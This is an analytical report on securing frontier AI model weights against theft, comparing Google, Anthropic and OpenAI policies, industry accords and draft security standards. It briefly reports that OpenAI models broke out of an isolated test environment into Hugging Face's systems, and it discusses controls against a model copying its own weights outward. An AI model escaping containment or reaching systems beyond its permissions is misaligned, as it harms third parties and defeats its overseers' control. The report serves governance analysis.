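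AI developers also depend on each other in a way that the airline example doesn't capture. Someone who steals a model that is good at hacking can remove its safeguards and use it to attack other developers. One company's weak security could directly raise the cost of protecting everyone else's models.

Thieves who look for soft targets make it risky to be the last company with weak security. Suppose a thief makes one attempt on one of four equally unprotected developers, with a 30% chance of success, so each developer has a 7.5% chance of losing its model. A developer that becomes more secure than the others can avoid that 7.5% risk. If the other three are already secure, the thief will go to the fourth, which then faces the full 30% risk. It can cut this to less than 1% by catching up, so its private gain from security is almost four times as large as when nobody else was secure.

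A developer that plans to publish its weights has much less reason to follow, because it has little to lose from a theft. Tipping therefore works best among companies that sell access to closed models, and even then thieves could still use an open model of similar ability.

### Falling behind

In the games so far, a developer weighs the cost of security against its own benefits. In a race, it also loses if a competitor overtakes it while it builds defences. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes this argument about safety measures in general. Anthropic argues that if one company paused to put protections in place and others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their influence and ability to do safety research.

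This argument also suits a company that wants to keep selling its best models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) points out that frontier developers are private companies trying to win market share, whatever their stated missions, and that competition may distort how they weigh the costs of acting responsibly. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance at GovAI, still agree that the collective-action problem is real.

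Fear of falling behind can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. If one developer acts alone, it may lose an extra amount to its competitor, which gains the same amount. If that amount is 2, the developer that acts gets −6 and the one that stays out gets 2. Acting together still brings 4 each, because neither falls behind. It is still stable for both to act or for neither to act, but each developer now has to be at least 75% sure that the other will act, compared with 50% before. If the amount is 5, a developer that stays out while the other acts gets 5, which is more than the 4 it would get by joining. It then prefers to stay out even if it is certain that the other will act, so inspections alone no longer help.

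DeepMind's claim could therefore be right about thieves without establishing which kind of collective-action problem developers face. Even if security protects society only when every developer adopts it, one developer may decline to adopt it in order to get ahead. It would be taking advantage of its competitor's slower research, not free-riding on its competitor's security.

Fear of theft usually has the opposite effect, because a developer that expects thieves to target its most valuable model gains more from security. In the original assurance game, raising that private gain from 6 to 9 reduces the loss from acting alone to 1, so a one-eighth chance that the other developer will act is enough to justify acting. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same increase makes acting alone worth 2, and free-riding is no longer attractive.

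However, once theft seems unavoidable, more fear may make a company less willing to invest in security. A company that believes a state can defeat level 4 security whenever it wants has less reason to pay for it, and may prefer to move faster and use its lead while it lasts. An actual theft can lead to both tighter security and a faster race, as in Dean's forecast, where China's theft leads the American company to tighten security but also intensifies the race between the two countries.

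Karnofsky might support a slowdown for the sake of security if Anthropic could be sure that the rest of the industry would do the same. But he doesn't think this is plausible, and he doesn't regard the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem.

The assurance game shows how he could be right. Suppose one of the two developers thinks the danger from theft is exaggerated and values the shared benefit at 3 instead of 8. If both act, it gets 6 + 3 − 10 = −1, so it stays out whatever the other does. The other developer would gladly have acted alongside it, but stays out too if it knows this. Neither inspections nor promises would change the result. Someone would have to persuade the sceptical company that the danger is real, pay part of its costs or force it to act.

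High costs can also make it harder to find out how dangerous models are. Williams and Freund note that under Anthropic's earlier policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have required very expensive protections or even a pause. The company therefore had a reason not to declare it. DeepMind's recommendations could create the same incentive at the automation threshold, especially since each developer tests its own models.

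The trade-off may change as models approach that threshold. Thiergart and colleagues expect the research a frontier model does inside the company to become worth more than what customers pay to use it. The company would then lose less revenue by isolating the model from the internet, and a theft would hurt it more. But any delay would also hurt it more, because a competitor with a similar model could make much more progress in that time.

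## Promises that depend on what competitors do

A developer that fears falling behind can promise strong security on the condition that its competitors provide it too. Google and Anthropic have both written such conditions into their safety policies. Google recommends a high level of security but allows itself to settle for less if others have less, while Anthropic promises a lower level and commits to going higher if others do or if it has a clear lead.

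### Google's comparison rule

When a model reaches one of the AI research thresholds, Google can find its weight security acceptable in two main ways. It can apply the recommended level, which is 3 for acceleration and 4 for automation. Or it can judge the existing protection adequate anyway, for example because it matches or exceeds "the level of security applied to other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles".

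Suppose four developers have models at the automation threshold, all guard them at level 2, and all use this rule. Each can point to three similar models with the same security, so the rule lets each stay at level 2 rather than reach the level 4 that Google recommends. They would also satisfy the rule if all four were at level 4, so it gives them no reason to change from whichever level they share.

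When security differs between developers, the result depends on which of the similar models counts, and Google doesn't specify this. If one developer is at level 4 and three are at level 2, a lenient reading allows all four to settle at level 2, because each can find another model with security no better than that. On a strict reading, a developer has to match the best-protected similar model. The three would have to rise to level 4, but the one already there could drop to level 2, the best that anybody else provides. The strict reading works much better with two developers at level 4, because neither could drop while the other stayed, and the remaining two would have to catch up.

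The rule makes sense if thieves always choose the least protected company. But it also allows Google to go without protection against thieves who can't switch to another company, such as a disgruntled employee.

The first developer to reach the automation threshold can't use the comparison, because no similar model exists. It has to reach level 4 or find some other reason to call its security adequate. This is fortunate, because security lowers the total risk most when only one developer has such a model. The exemption becomes available once a second developer reaches the threshold with weaker protection. However, companies may use these models only internally, so Google would often have to guess what a competitor's model can do and how well the competitor guards it.

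Google uses comparisons more sparingly for its other safeguards. When it decides whether a model that could help with weapons or cyberattacks is safe to release, it may consider how well other public models prevent the same misuse. It doesn't list other companies' models among its considerations for releasing a model at an AI research threshold. Google doesn't explain the difference, but it makes sense because a model that sabotages its own developer's research does the same damage however careful competitors are.

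### Marginal risk and the total

Google's comparison is based on marginal risk, which is the risk one developer's model adds, given the models and safeguards that others already have. Marginal risk is often the right thing to consider in a single decision. If anyone can download a dangerous model, securing an equally dangerous one changes little. But the reasoning fails when every developer relies on it at once.

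In the earlier example, four developers each had an independent 30% chance per year of losing their weights, so the chance of at least one theft was 76%. Without any one of them, it would be 66%, so each developer can truthfully say that its model adds only about 10 percentage points. The four contributions total 41 points, which leaves 35 points not attributed to any developer. If a thief instead makes a single attempt and all four are equally easy to rob, the chance of a theft is 30% with or without any particular developer, so each adds nothing to the risk even though the four together create all of it.

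Anthropic also allows itself to argue from marginal risk, but attaches duties to the argument. If it judges the total risk from AI systems like its own to be high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it has to explain itself in its Risk Report, an assessment that it publishes every three to six months. The report must describe:

- how Anthropic's models and safeguards compare with competitors'
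- how much the comparison influenced its decision
- the benefits of continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must also approve the report. Google's framework has no such requirements for its comparison rule. Google aims to inform governments about a model that poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but a company that has found its security adequate by comparison may conclude it has no such risk to report.

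### How Anthropic's policy changed

Under the first versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and release if it couldn't put the required protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. Williams and Freund point out that this promise always had an escape clause. At first the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic would also invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

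Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026 and dropped the commitment to pause. Its stated reason was that a developer pausing alone could fall behind, which it called a collective-action problem. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic moved protection against state hackers from its own commitments to the industry recommendations, but kept the protections it already had. In April, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate.

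Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated AI research more than once since then. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, a model crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research is a plausible main cause. Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. If progress in a normal year is worth a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double the pace must be worth an 81-fold increase (9²).

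In July, Anthropic specified that the overall pace of research has to rise. If AI tools doubled the speed of research but other obstacles halved it, progress would look unchanged and the model would stay below the threshold on this test. This choice is reasonable for identifying the start of runaway self-improvement, which is Anthropic's aim, but it works less well for theft. A thief cares how much the model would speed up their own research, and a model could be extremely useful to them even if its developer's progress remained steady.

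At this threshold, Anthropic recommends that frontier developers have security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Stealing weights should not make even teams backed by leading states significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The recommendation also covers insiders with the highest access, up to the chief executive. Anthropic is stricter than Google in one respect, because Google recommends only level 3 for a model that has doubled the pace of progress but can't replace researchers.

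Anthropic doesn't promise to reach SL4 itself. Its plan includes "moonshot" research projects on unusually strong security, central records of all important AI development work, and AI systems that search those records for suspicious behaviour. It says it expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but can't by itself guarantee that such advanced AI will be safe.

### Exploratory projects and the calendar

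Anthropic reports on the moonshot projects in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of goals that it grades itself on. One is a mock research environment that shows how its staff would work under extreme security. In May 2026, Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase from mid-May to the end of September because it wanted to put the resources into ordinary security improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

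By October it had built prototype environments, run work in them to measure the lost productivity, listed the controls it would need, and begun putting some of them into production. It planned to run models in isolated environments soon, but had done little on the physical security these would require. A second project, which checks that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, had produced a working prototype.

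These projects could make SL4 cheaper later, and the measurements of lost productivity would be valuable to other developers if Anthropic published them. But the projects are unlikely to provide enough security in time. Anthropic thinks its models could cross the automated research threshold as soon as early 2027. It aims to complete only "a strong majority" of its list of ordinary security improvements by 1 July 2027, and Gekker and colleagues estimated that SL4 would take a company two to three years. If a model does cross the threshold in early 2027, Anthropic will probably hold it with less security than it recommends to everyone else.

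### Members of a credible regime

Anthropic's industry recommendation depends on who agrees to follow it. Anthropic says developers should guard against the strongest plausible attackers outside a "credible industry-wide safety regime", while members of the regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". It doesn't explain this further. Presumably, a member that stole a model would still have to run it under the regime's safeguards, so the theft might cost the victim a lot of money without leading to a catastrophe.

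The necessary level of security would then depend on who stayed outside the regime. If only American companies joined, level 4 would remain necessary because foreign intelligence agencies would still be outside. If every state with highly capable hackers joined, the strongest attackers left might be crime syndicates, and level 3 could be enough. Even one such state outside the regime would make level 4 necessary, so developers could save money on security only after all of them had joined.

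Even then, relaxing security would be risky because a promise not to steal is hard to verify. A careful developer would keep its defences in place until the regime had shown it could catch cheating members. The idea is a better reason to negotiate than to spend less now. Governments that dislike the cost of level 4 could reduce it for everyone by becoming credible members.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

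In an appendix, Anthropic makes competitor-contingent commitments, which are promises that take effect only if competitors behave in a stated way. The first two in the table apply only to models that cross the automated research threshold.

| Scenario | Evidence that Anthropic needs | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
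| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, with delays if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence of a significant improvement that Anthropic could copy for no more than it cost the competitor | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

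The promise for a clear leader applies when acting alone does the most good, but it lasts only as long as the lead. If Anthropic were four months ahead and needed two years to reach SL4, it could delay for four months and then continue without SL4. If it had already trained the model, a thief could also copy the weights during the delay.

The promise to match careful competitors applies only if every competitor is careful. If three had excellent security and a fourth had very little, the promise would not apply, yet this is the situation DeepMind worries about. The promise also can't get strong security started, because if every developer made it, they could all wait indefinitely for the others to have strong protection first without breaking it.

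Anthropic's promise to copy better safeguards can cover expensive measures as well as cheap ones, because it compares Anthropic's cost with the competitor's. If Google moved its AI research to level 4, Anthropic would have to make a serious effort to follow, unless Google's own data centres and chips made the change much cheaper for Google. Google has made no matching promise. If Anthropic moved first, Google could still compare itself with a less secure developer, at least on the lenient reading of its rule. A move by Google would therefore create a stronger obligation than a move by Anthropic.

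### OpenAI and Meta

The safeguards chapter of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, also has a section on marginal risk. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, a model that reaches the "High" level for self-improvement triggers security controls. OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do at the upper level, "Critical", the level closest to DeepMind's concern about runaway progress.

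In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets new legal requirements. It has risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control, but none specifically for AI self-improvement. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach. In August, the company was preparing a new version.

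| Policy | Weight security at the AI research thresholds | Role of competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Google, version 3.1 | Level 3 for acceleration and level 4 for automation, as recommendations | Google may accept less if its security matches that of similar models |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Roughly SL4 as a recommendation to the industry; exploratory projects as its own plan | Anthropic promises more in three scenarios, and must explain any reliance on marginal risk |
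| OpenAI, 2025 version | Security controls at High; no response specified at Critical | The framework includes marginal risk among the considerations for safeguards |

Meta had no separate threshold for AI research in December 2025, so a Meta model that could automate research would have received stronger security only if it had also crossed another threshold. This matters to Google because Meta's models are close enough to Google's in general ability for Meta's security to become one of the benchmarks for the comparison rule.

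### Escape clauses and candour

An escape clause can make a company look more committed than it is. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic after the rewrite, because the company had let others believe its promise to pause was binding. They were also critical at first, and still think Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a costly signal that the danger was serious, and a report that calls the risk unacceptable but then justifies a release will not alarm people in the same way.

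Williams and Freund nevertheless came to prefer the new policy to its alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, but it would have fallen behind. It could also have kept the promise and later used the escape clause, but this would have tempted it to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They think it is better for the company to admit what it will not do alone. The same reasoning counts against Google's comparison rule. Google recommends level 4 but keeps an exception that it can use when level 4 becomes inconvenient, so it faces the same temptation, which Anthropic has at least acknowledged.

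Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite, gives a further reason. As ASL-3 approached, it looked difficult but achievable, which pushed many departments to work together. The next level seemed so far out of reach that the urgency disappeared, and staff had little choice but to improve security gradually and hope that they would not need the full standard soon. He concludes that public goals work best when they are ambitious and achievable. As an Anthropic employee he has an interest in defending the change, but his account is specific and rather unflattering to the company. If he is right, a level 4 recommendation may do little to speed up work at a developer that doesn't believe it can reach that level.

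He also thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity, not a warning. If he is right, a unilateral pause would shift the lead towards the developers least inclined to protect their models. That is a strong argument against stopping all development for years, but a weaker one against spending more on security while development continues, which slows a company somewhat without making it give up its whole position.

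### Slowing down alone

Two companies slowed down in 2026 without waiting for competitors. In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. During internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models had broken out of their isolated environment and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also mentions early evidence that the company's forthcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

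On 30 November, Anthropic postponed the release of its next model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news.

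Both cases show that a leading company can withstand some delay on its own, and the share price suggests investors don't always punish it. They provide little evidence about level 4. Six weeks is a tiny fraction of the years Karnofsky thought protection against states might require. A delayed release also does nothing directly to prevent theft, because the weights already exist and the company can keep using them internally. OpenAI's pause is somewhat more relevant, since a training run that hasn't happened leaves no weights to steal.

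### Races to the bottom and to the top

A conditional promise can spread weak security as well as strong. Williams and Freund fear that other companies will cite Anthropic's rewrite as a reason to weaken their own commitments without adding the reports and public goals that Anthropic introduced. Google's comparison rule can spread weak security more directly. If one developer lowers its security, every developer with a similar model gains a reason to judge a lower level adequate, and each one that then lowers its own security strengthens that reason for the others.

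In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the opposite process, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies become much more interested in that practice. He admits that competition also drives a race to the bottom, but he thinks setting an example is a powerful way to counteract it.

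A recent case fits his account. Anthropic committed on its own to embedded evaluators, outside experts working inside the company with access similar to an employee's. On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own first phase, with four outside organisations, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The White House had advocated similar steps, so Anthropic's example was not the only possible cause.

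Recruits, customers and journalists can see whether a company has embedded evaluators, but not how many of its engineers could copy its weights. A company gains little reputation from security that outsiders can't observe, so Amodei's mechanism should work worse for weight security than for most other safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026) objects more broadly, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that even Anthropic's standard is woefully inadequate, and that the company draws competitors into a faster capability race while drawing them towards that standard. Anthropic's example on weight security also falls short of the goal as long as the company has not reached SL4.

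### Companies that judge themselves

Google decides which models are similar to its own, how well their owners protect them and whether the comparison justifies less security. Anthropic decides whether it has enough evidence that a competitor is careful. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a newsletter commentary, objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself what a good argument is. Williams and Freund likewise think that Anthropic will mostly be evaluating its own work.

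Anthropic provides for some outside judgment. If a Risk Report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version omits important information, at least one external reviewer must see the nearly complete text. Companies have especially strong reasons to withhold details such as how they secure their weights, so a report on such a model would probably need a review. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. But Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. Reviewers also receive Anthropic's account of its competitors without access to the competitors' systems, so they could test its description of its own security much better than its comparison with others.

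Williams and Freund also conclude that if the main obstacle is a collective-action problem, as Anthropic argues, the company should push harder for regulation and could make more promises that don't depend on anyone else, such as minimum spending on its safety goals. Anthropic has since moved toward the first, with Amodei's November essay outlining federal legislation. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly calls for collective action among frontier developers combined with government intervention.

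### What would make conditional promises work

A conditional promise works only if its trigger is clear in advance. "Strong evidence" that competitors are careful is too vague, because a developer that would rather not act could say the condition had not been met. A better trigger would name the capability, the companies that count and the level of security they must reach. It should also depend on competitors' commitments rather than their finished defences. For example, each developer could promise to begin work on level 4 on a fixed date if all the others had signed the same promise by then. No developer would have to go first or spend much before knowing who had joined.

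Competitors also have to be able to check whether the others have kept their promises. Suppose a developer has three competitors that have all reached level 4, and each has an independent 80% chance of being able to prove it. The chance that all three succeed is 0.8³, or about 51%, so a promise that requires strong evidence about every competitor would fail almost half the time even though all three had reached the level. At a 95% chance each, it would fail only about 14% of the time. Developers could improve the odds by letting inspectors confirm a few facts that reveal little about weak points, such as how many people can access the weights or whether hardware limits how fast data can leave.

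An outside judge must decide whether the trigger has occurred and whether the company that made the promise has responded. That judge needs access to several developers, which no reviewer chosen by a single company has. Anthropic thinks it would be best for third parties to decide which developers must show that their systems are safe and whether their arguments are good enough. A trusted judge could be enough in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma the judge must also be able to impose a penalty.

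The promise must also last long enough for others to rely on it. Anthropic commits to publishing changes to its policy no later than the day they take effect, so a competitor that had spent two years building level 4 security in response to a promise could lose its reason for doing so without warning. A notice period of a year or two, about as long as the security takes to build, would make a conditional promise much safer for competitors to act on.

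## Voluntary security standards shared by developers

Developers that tie their own security to that of competitors need to know what those competitors have promised and whether they have kept their promises. They could learn this through a shared standard. Google DeepMind called for common industry standards in February 2025 but did not describe one.

To prevent theft, a standard needs a common list of measures, so that two companies at level 4 have comparable defences. Outsiders must be able to check those defences without revealing weak points to thieves. A company that falls short must also face consequences, at least if developers are in a prisoner's dilemma rather than an assurance game.

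### What six companies signed at the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose AI developer xAI is now part of SpaceX. They agreed that companies should have:

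- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, covering cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats among other risks
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

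The accord does not cover the theft of weights. Its closest provision is on internal controls, where the companies agree to ensure that their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Such controls could help stop a model from copying its own weights to an outside computer, but they would not stop a spy or a disgruntled employee from stealing them.

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of 2026. By the end of January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the one for internal standards, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

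Because each company writes its own internal standards, the accord provides no common list of measures. An auditor can find that a company's controls work as intended without establishing that they are strong. The auditors' reports go to the company's own board, so competitors may never see them. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump said the companies were "going to be policing each other", but that is hard to do without access to each other's audits. He also called the accord "morally binding", though it has no legal force.

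Still, the companies could use the accord to agree on weight security. They promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, according to Singh's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* (2026). In early December they had not fully defined the "critical areas" that their controls must monitor, according to *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. They could add theft to those areas and ask the auditors they are already hiring to check for it.

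### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's main guide to developers' own security, *Foundational Security Practices*, dates from July 2024, before DeepMind had recommended any security level. Most later titles in the Forum's *Publications* concern tests, capability thresholds and safeguards against misuse, though two briefs from 2026 cover distillation and the security of AI agents. *Frontier Mitigations*, the Forum's 2025 report on how members reduce severe risks, covers AI systems that do AI research but explicitly leaves out organisational security.

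The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, gave a reason for this modest output when he testified to a US House committee in June 2026. He argues in *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) that new AI capabilities don't require new kinds of security practice, and that much of what matters is familiar, such as limits on access, continuous monitoring and practice attacks. This is a fair description of RAND's level 2 and much of level 3. It fits level 4 less well, since RAND's experts couldn't agree whether some of the measures at that level would work.

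The Forum also published a report on third-party assessments in 2025, but as of September 2026 it had announced no audit of any member's security and no penalty for members with weak security. It may have given members more detailed advice in private. Its *Progress Update* of February 2026 described plans to develop and share material too sensitive to publish. If the Forum has produced a private list of security measures, members can use it, but outsiders can't judge members against it.

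### Warnings between competitors

The Frontier Model Forum has gone further in sharing information. In March 2025, all its members signed an agreement to tell one another about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities specific to frontier AI. Under its *FMF Information Sharing* arrangements, threats include attempts to gain unauthorised access to models, and members may share details of who is attacking and how.

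Such warnings can protect the least secure developer without requiring it to meet a higher security level. Suppose a thief tries the same method on four developers in turn, with a 30% chance of success each time. If the developers don't share warnings, the method has a 76% chance of working at least once. Now suppose developers notice half of the failed attempts and immediately warn the others, who can then block the method. Each attempt has a 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 probability of failing unnoticed, which leaves the thief free to try the next developer. The chance of at least one theft falls to 0.3 × (1 + 0.35 + 0.35² + 0.35³), or about 45%.

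In the earlier example, one developer that cut its own risk tenfold lowered the total risk only to 67%. Sharing warnings could therefore reduce the total more than a large security programme at a single company, probably at a much lower cost. The calculation assumes that warnings arrive in time and that the other developers can act on them. The arrangement would fail against a thief who attacked all four at once, or an intelligence agency whose failed attempts nobody noticed.

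Members can also free-ride on this arrangement more easily than on weight security itself. A company that reports an attack helps its competitors, risks embarrassment and gains nothing from the report, and it can still receive other members' warnings if it never reports anything. Sharing is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), an outside assessment of AI companies, found no clear details of how members had implemented or used the agreement.

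The best evidence that developers use the Forum comes from their efforts to stop distillation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts to distill their models. Sharing makes sense for each company because someone who distills Claude may well be doing the same to ChatGPT, and a list of fraudulent accounts reveals little about a company's defences.

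The joint effort has not stopped distillation. In June, the think tank CNAS (2026) judged existing defences insufficient, and in September both Anthropic and OpenAI made new accusations. More accusations could mean more distillation or better detection, so their number alone doesn't show whether cooperation is working. Cooperation on weight theft would be harder, because a useful warning about a break-in often has to explain which defence failed, and a company has good reason to keep that from competitors.

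### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

The SL5 Task Force has written by far the most detailed list of measures. In the 2025 talk *Security*, its co-leader described it as a group of around 40 people. By March 2026, its technical work alone involved about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and staff of data centre operators. That month, Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of the draft standard.

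The draft builds on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security measures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that high-security organisations commonly use. Thiergart and colleagues list only what level 5 adds or changes, so a company that already follows the catalogue can see what it still has to do. For example, only software that has passed tests and carries a valid digital signature may run on systems with direct access to the weights. Traffic between sites must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one device doesn't expose the data. No one may enter the most sensitive areas alone.

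Some of these measures depend on AI chipmakers. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that can protect a model even if an attacker controls the computer around them, but on Nvidia's Blackwell chips part of this protection still relies on that computer's main processor. New hardware features take years to develop. A chipmaker is more likely to build them if its largest customers all ask for the same ones, so a shared list can help developers even if nobody enforces it.

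The draft includes no outside check on how companies apply it. Its rules for buildings come from US government standards for rooms that hold classified information, but a company's own chief security officer or site manager decides whether a building complies. The company also decides which of its models need level 5 protection, so two developers could both follow the standard even if one gave that protection to every model that can automate AI research and the other gave it to none.

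Adopting the standard is also voluntary. The Task Force wants to give developers the option of level 5, and a company that never takes it up breaks no promise. This is a sensible way to get competitors to work on a draft together, but it leaves open whether they will ever adopt the standard. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by the Institute for Security and Technology, the non-profit that hosts the group, says that on the current path AI will likely automate AI research before anyone reaches level 5.

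The draft also covers the wrong level for DeepMind's purposes. DeepMind recommends level 4 for a model at the automation threshold, but the draft lists additions for level 5, and a company aiming for level 4 can't tell which of them it can leave out. RAND has a list for level 4, but DeepMind doesn't adopt it.

The draft's acknowledgements list OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief. Everyone listed from Google and Google DeepMind had left those companies, and nobody from Meta is listed. The list was not final and includes only people who wanted to be named, so current Google or Meta staff may have taken part without being named.

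| Company | Frontier Model Forum | White House accord | Current staff named in the SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Member | Signed | Yes |
| OpenAI | Member | Signed | Yes |
| Google | Member | Signed | No, only former staff |
| Meta | Member | Signed | No |
| Amazon | Member | Did not sign | No |
| Microsoft | Member | Did not sign | No |
| SpaceX | Not a member | Signed | No |
| Nvidia | Not a member | Signed | No |

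The four companies that had models of similar general ability in spring 2026 belong to the Forum and signed the accord. But a standard agreed by the signatories would leave out Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest cloud companies, even though a thief can steal a model from the company hosting it as well as from its developer. The Forum's warnings may not reach SpaceX.

### NIST's voluntary guidance

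NIST writes standards that companies can choose to adopt. It isn't a regulator and doesn't inspect AI developers. Its AI centre, CAISI, tests models and has voluntary arrangements to exchange information with many frontier developers, according to Meserole.

NIST and CAISI have consulted the industry on related subjects. In 2024 the Forum commented on NIST's draft guidance about the misuse of powerful models, in 2025 on an outline for a testing standard, and in March 2026 on CAISI's questions about the security of AI agents. However, a developer that wants to protect its weights against a foreign intelligence agency still has to combine general guidance such as SP 800-53 with RAND's lists and the Task Force's draft.

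*AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on preventing people from secretly tampering with AI models, proposes that NIST and CAISI write voluntary security standards specifically for frontier developers. The standards would have three levels based on RAND's scale, with the second level corresponding to RAND's SL4 and the third to SL5. NIST would add protection against the attackers that SL4 covers in a later stage. Anyone who can alter a model's weights can probably copy them too, so many of the measures against tampering would also prevent theft.

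A NIST standard would have advantages over one written by developers. Companies outside the Forum could use it on equal terms, and government departments could refer to it in contracts. Nobody could dismiss it as a list that the largest developers had chosen to suit their own facilities. But it was proposed only in June 2026, after DeepMind had been recommending level 4 for well over a year. Anthropic thinks it could cross its own threshold for automated research as soon as early 2027.

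### Competition law

Competitors that agree on how to run their businesses risk breaking antitrust law, which in the United States prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. The Frontier Model Forum worked with members' lawyers for about a year to define the scope of its information-sharing, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Meserole still asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law.

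The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. If they only exchange warnings about hackers or describe how to guard a server, customers lose nothing. If they agree that nobody will release a model until everyone has reached security level 4, they restrict what customers can buy, and a court might see this as a way to avoid competing. But strong security may well require developers to slow down, and a developer that fears falling behind wants its competitors to slow down as well.

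Developers can lower the antitrust risk by letting an independent body write the standard and deciding separately whether to adopt it. But each then has to decide without an agreement about what the others will do, so they lose some of the assurance of a joint commitment. A government can remove more of the legal uncertainty by stating in advance which kinds of cooperation it will not challenge.

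### Audits without a map for thieves

An independent auditor could inspect a developer under a confidentiality agreement and publish only whether the developer had reached a certain security level. Competitors would get the assurance they need without learning how the defences work. Some facts are easy to verify, such as how many people can read the weights. Hardware may help verify others. The draft SL5 standard calls for chips with attestation, the ability to produce cryptographic evidence of which software they are running. An auditor could use this evidence to confirm that a system runs only approved software, without studying the software itself.

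It's much harder to verify that a system can withstand the attackers it is designed to stop. RAND's fourth class of attackers consists of 100 specialists with a year and up to $10 million. A realistic test would need a similar team, and testing four developers each year would cost up to $40 million. The money is a minor obstacle in an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Finding 400 people with the skills of a leading intelligence agency would be far harder, and even they would lack the spies and infrastructure that a state can use.

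Auditors also create a security risk. A firm that inspected every frontier developer would know the weak points of all of them, which would make it an attractive target for thieves. It could reduce this risk by keeping its notes on each developer at that developer's site and using separate teams, but the teams would then find it harder to apply the same standard everywhere.

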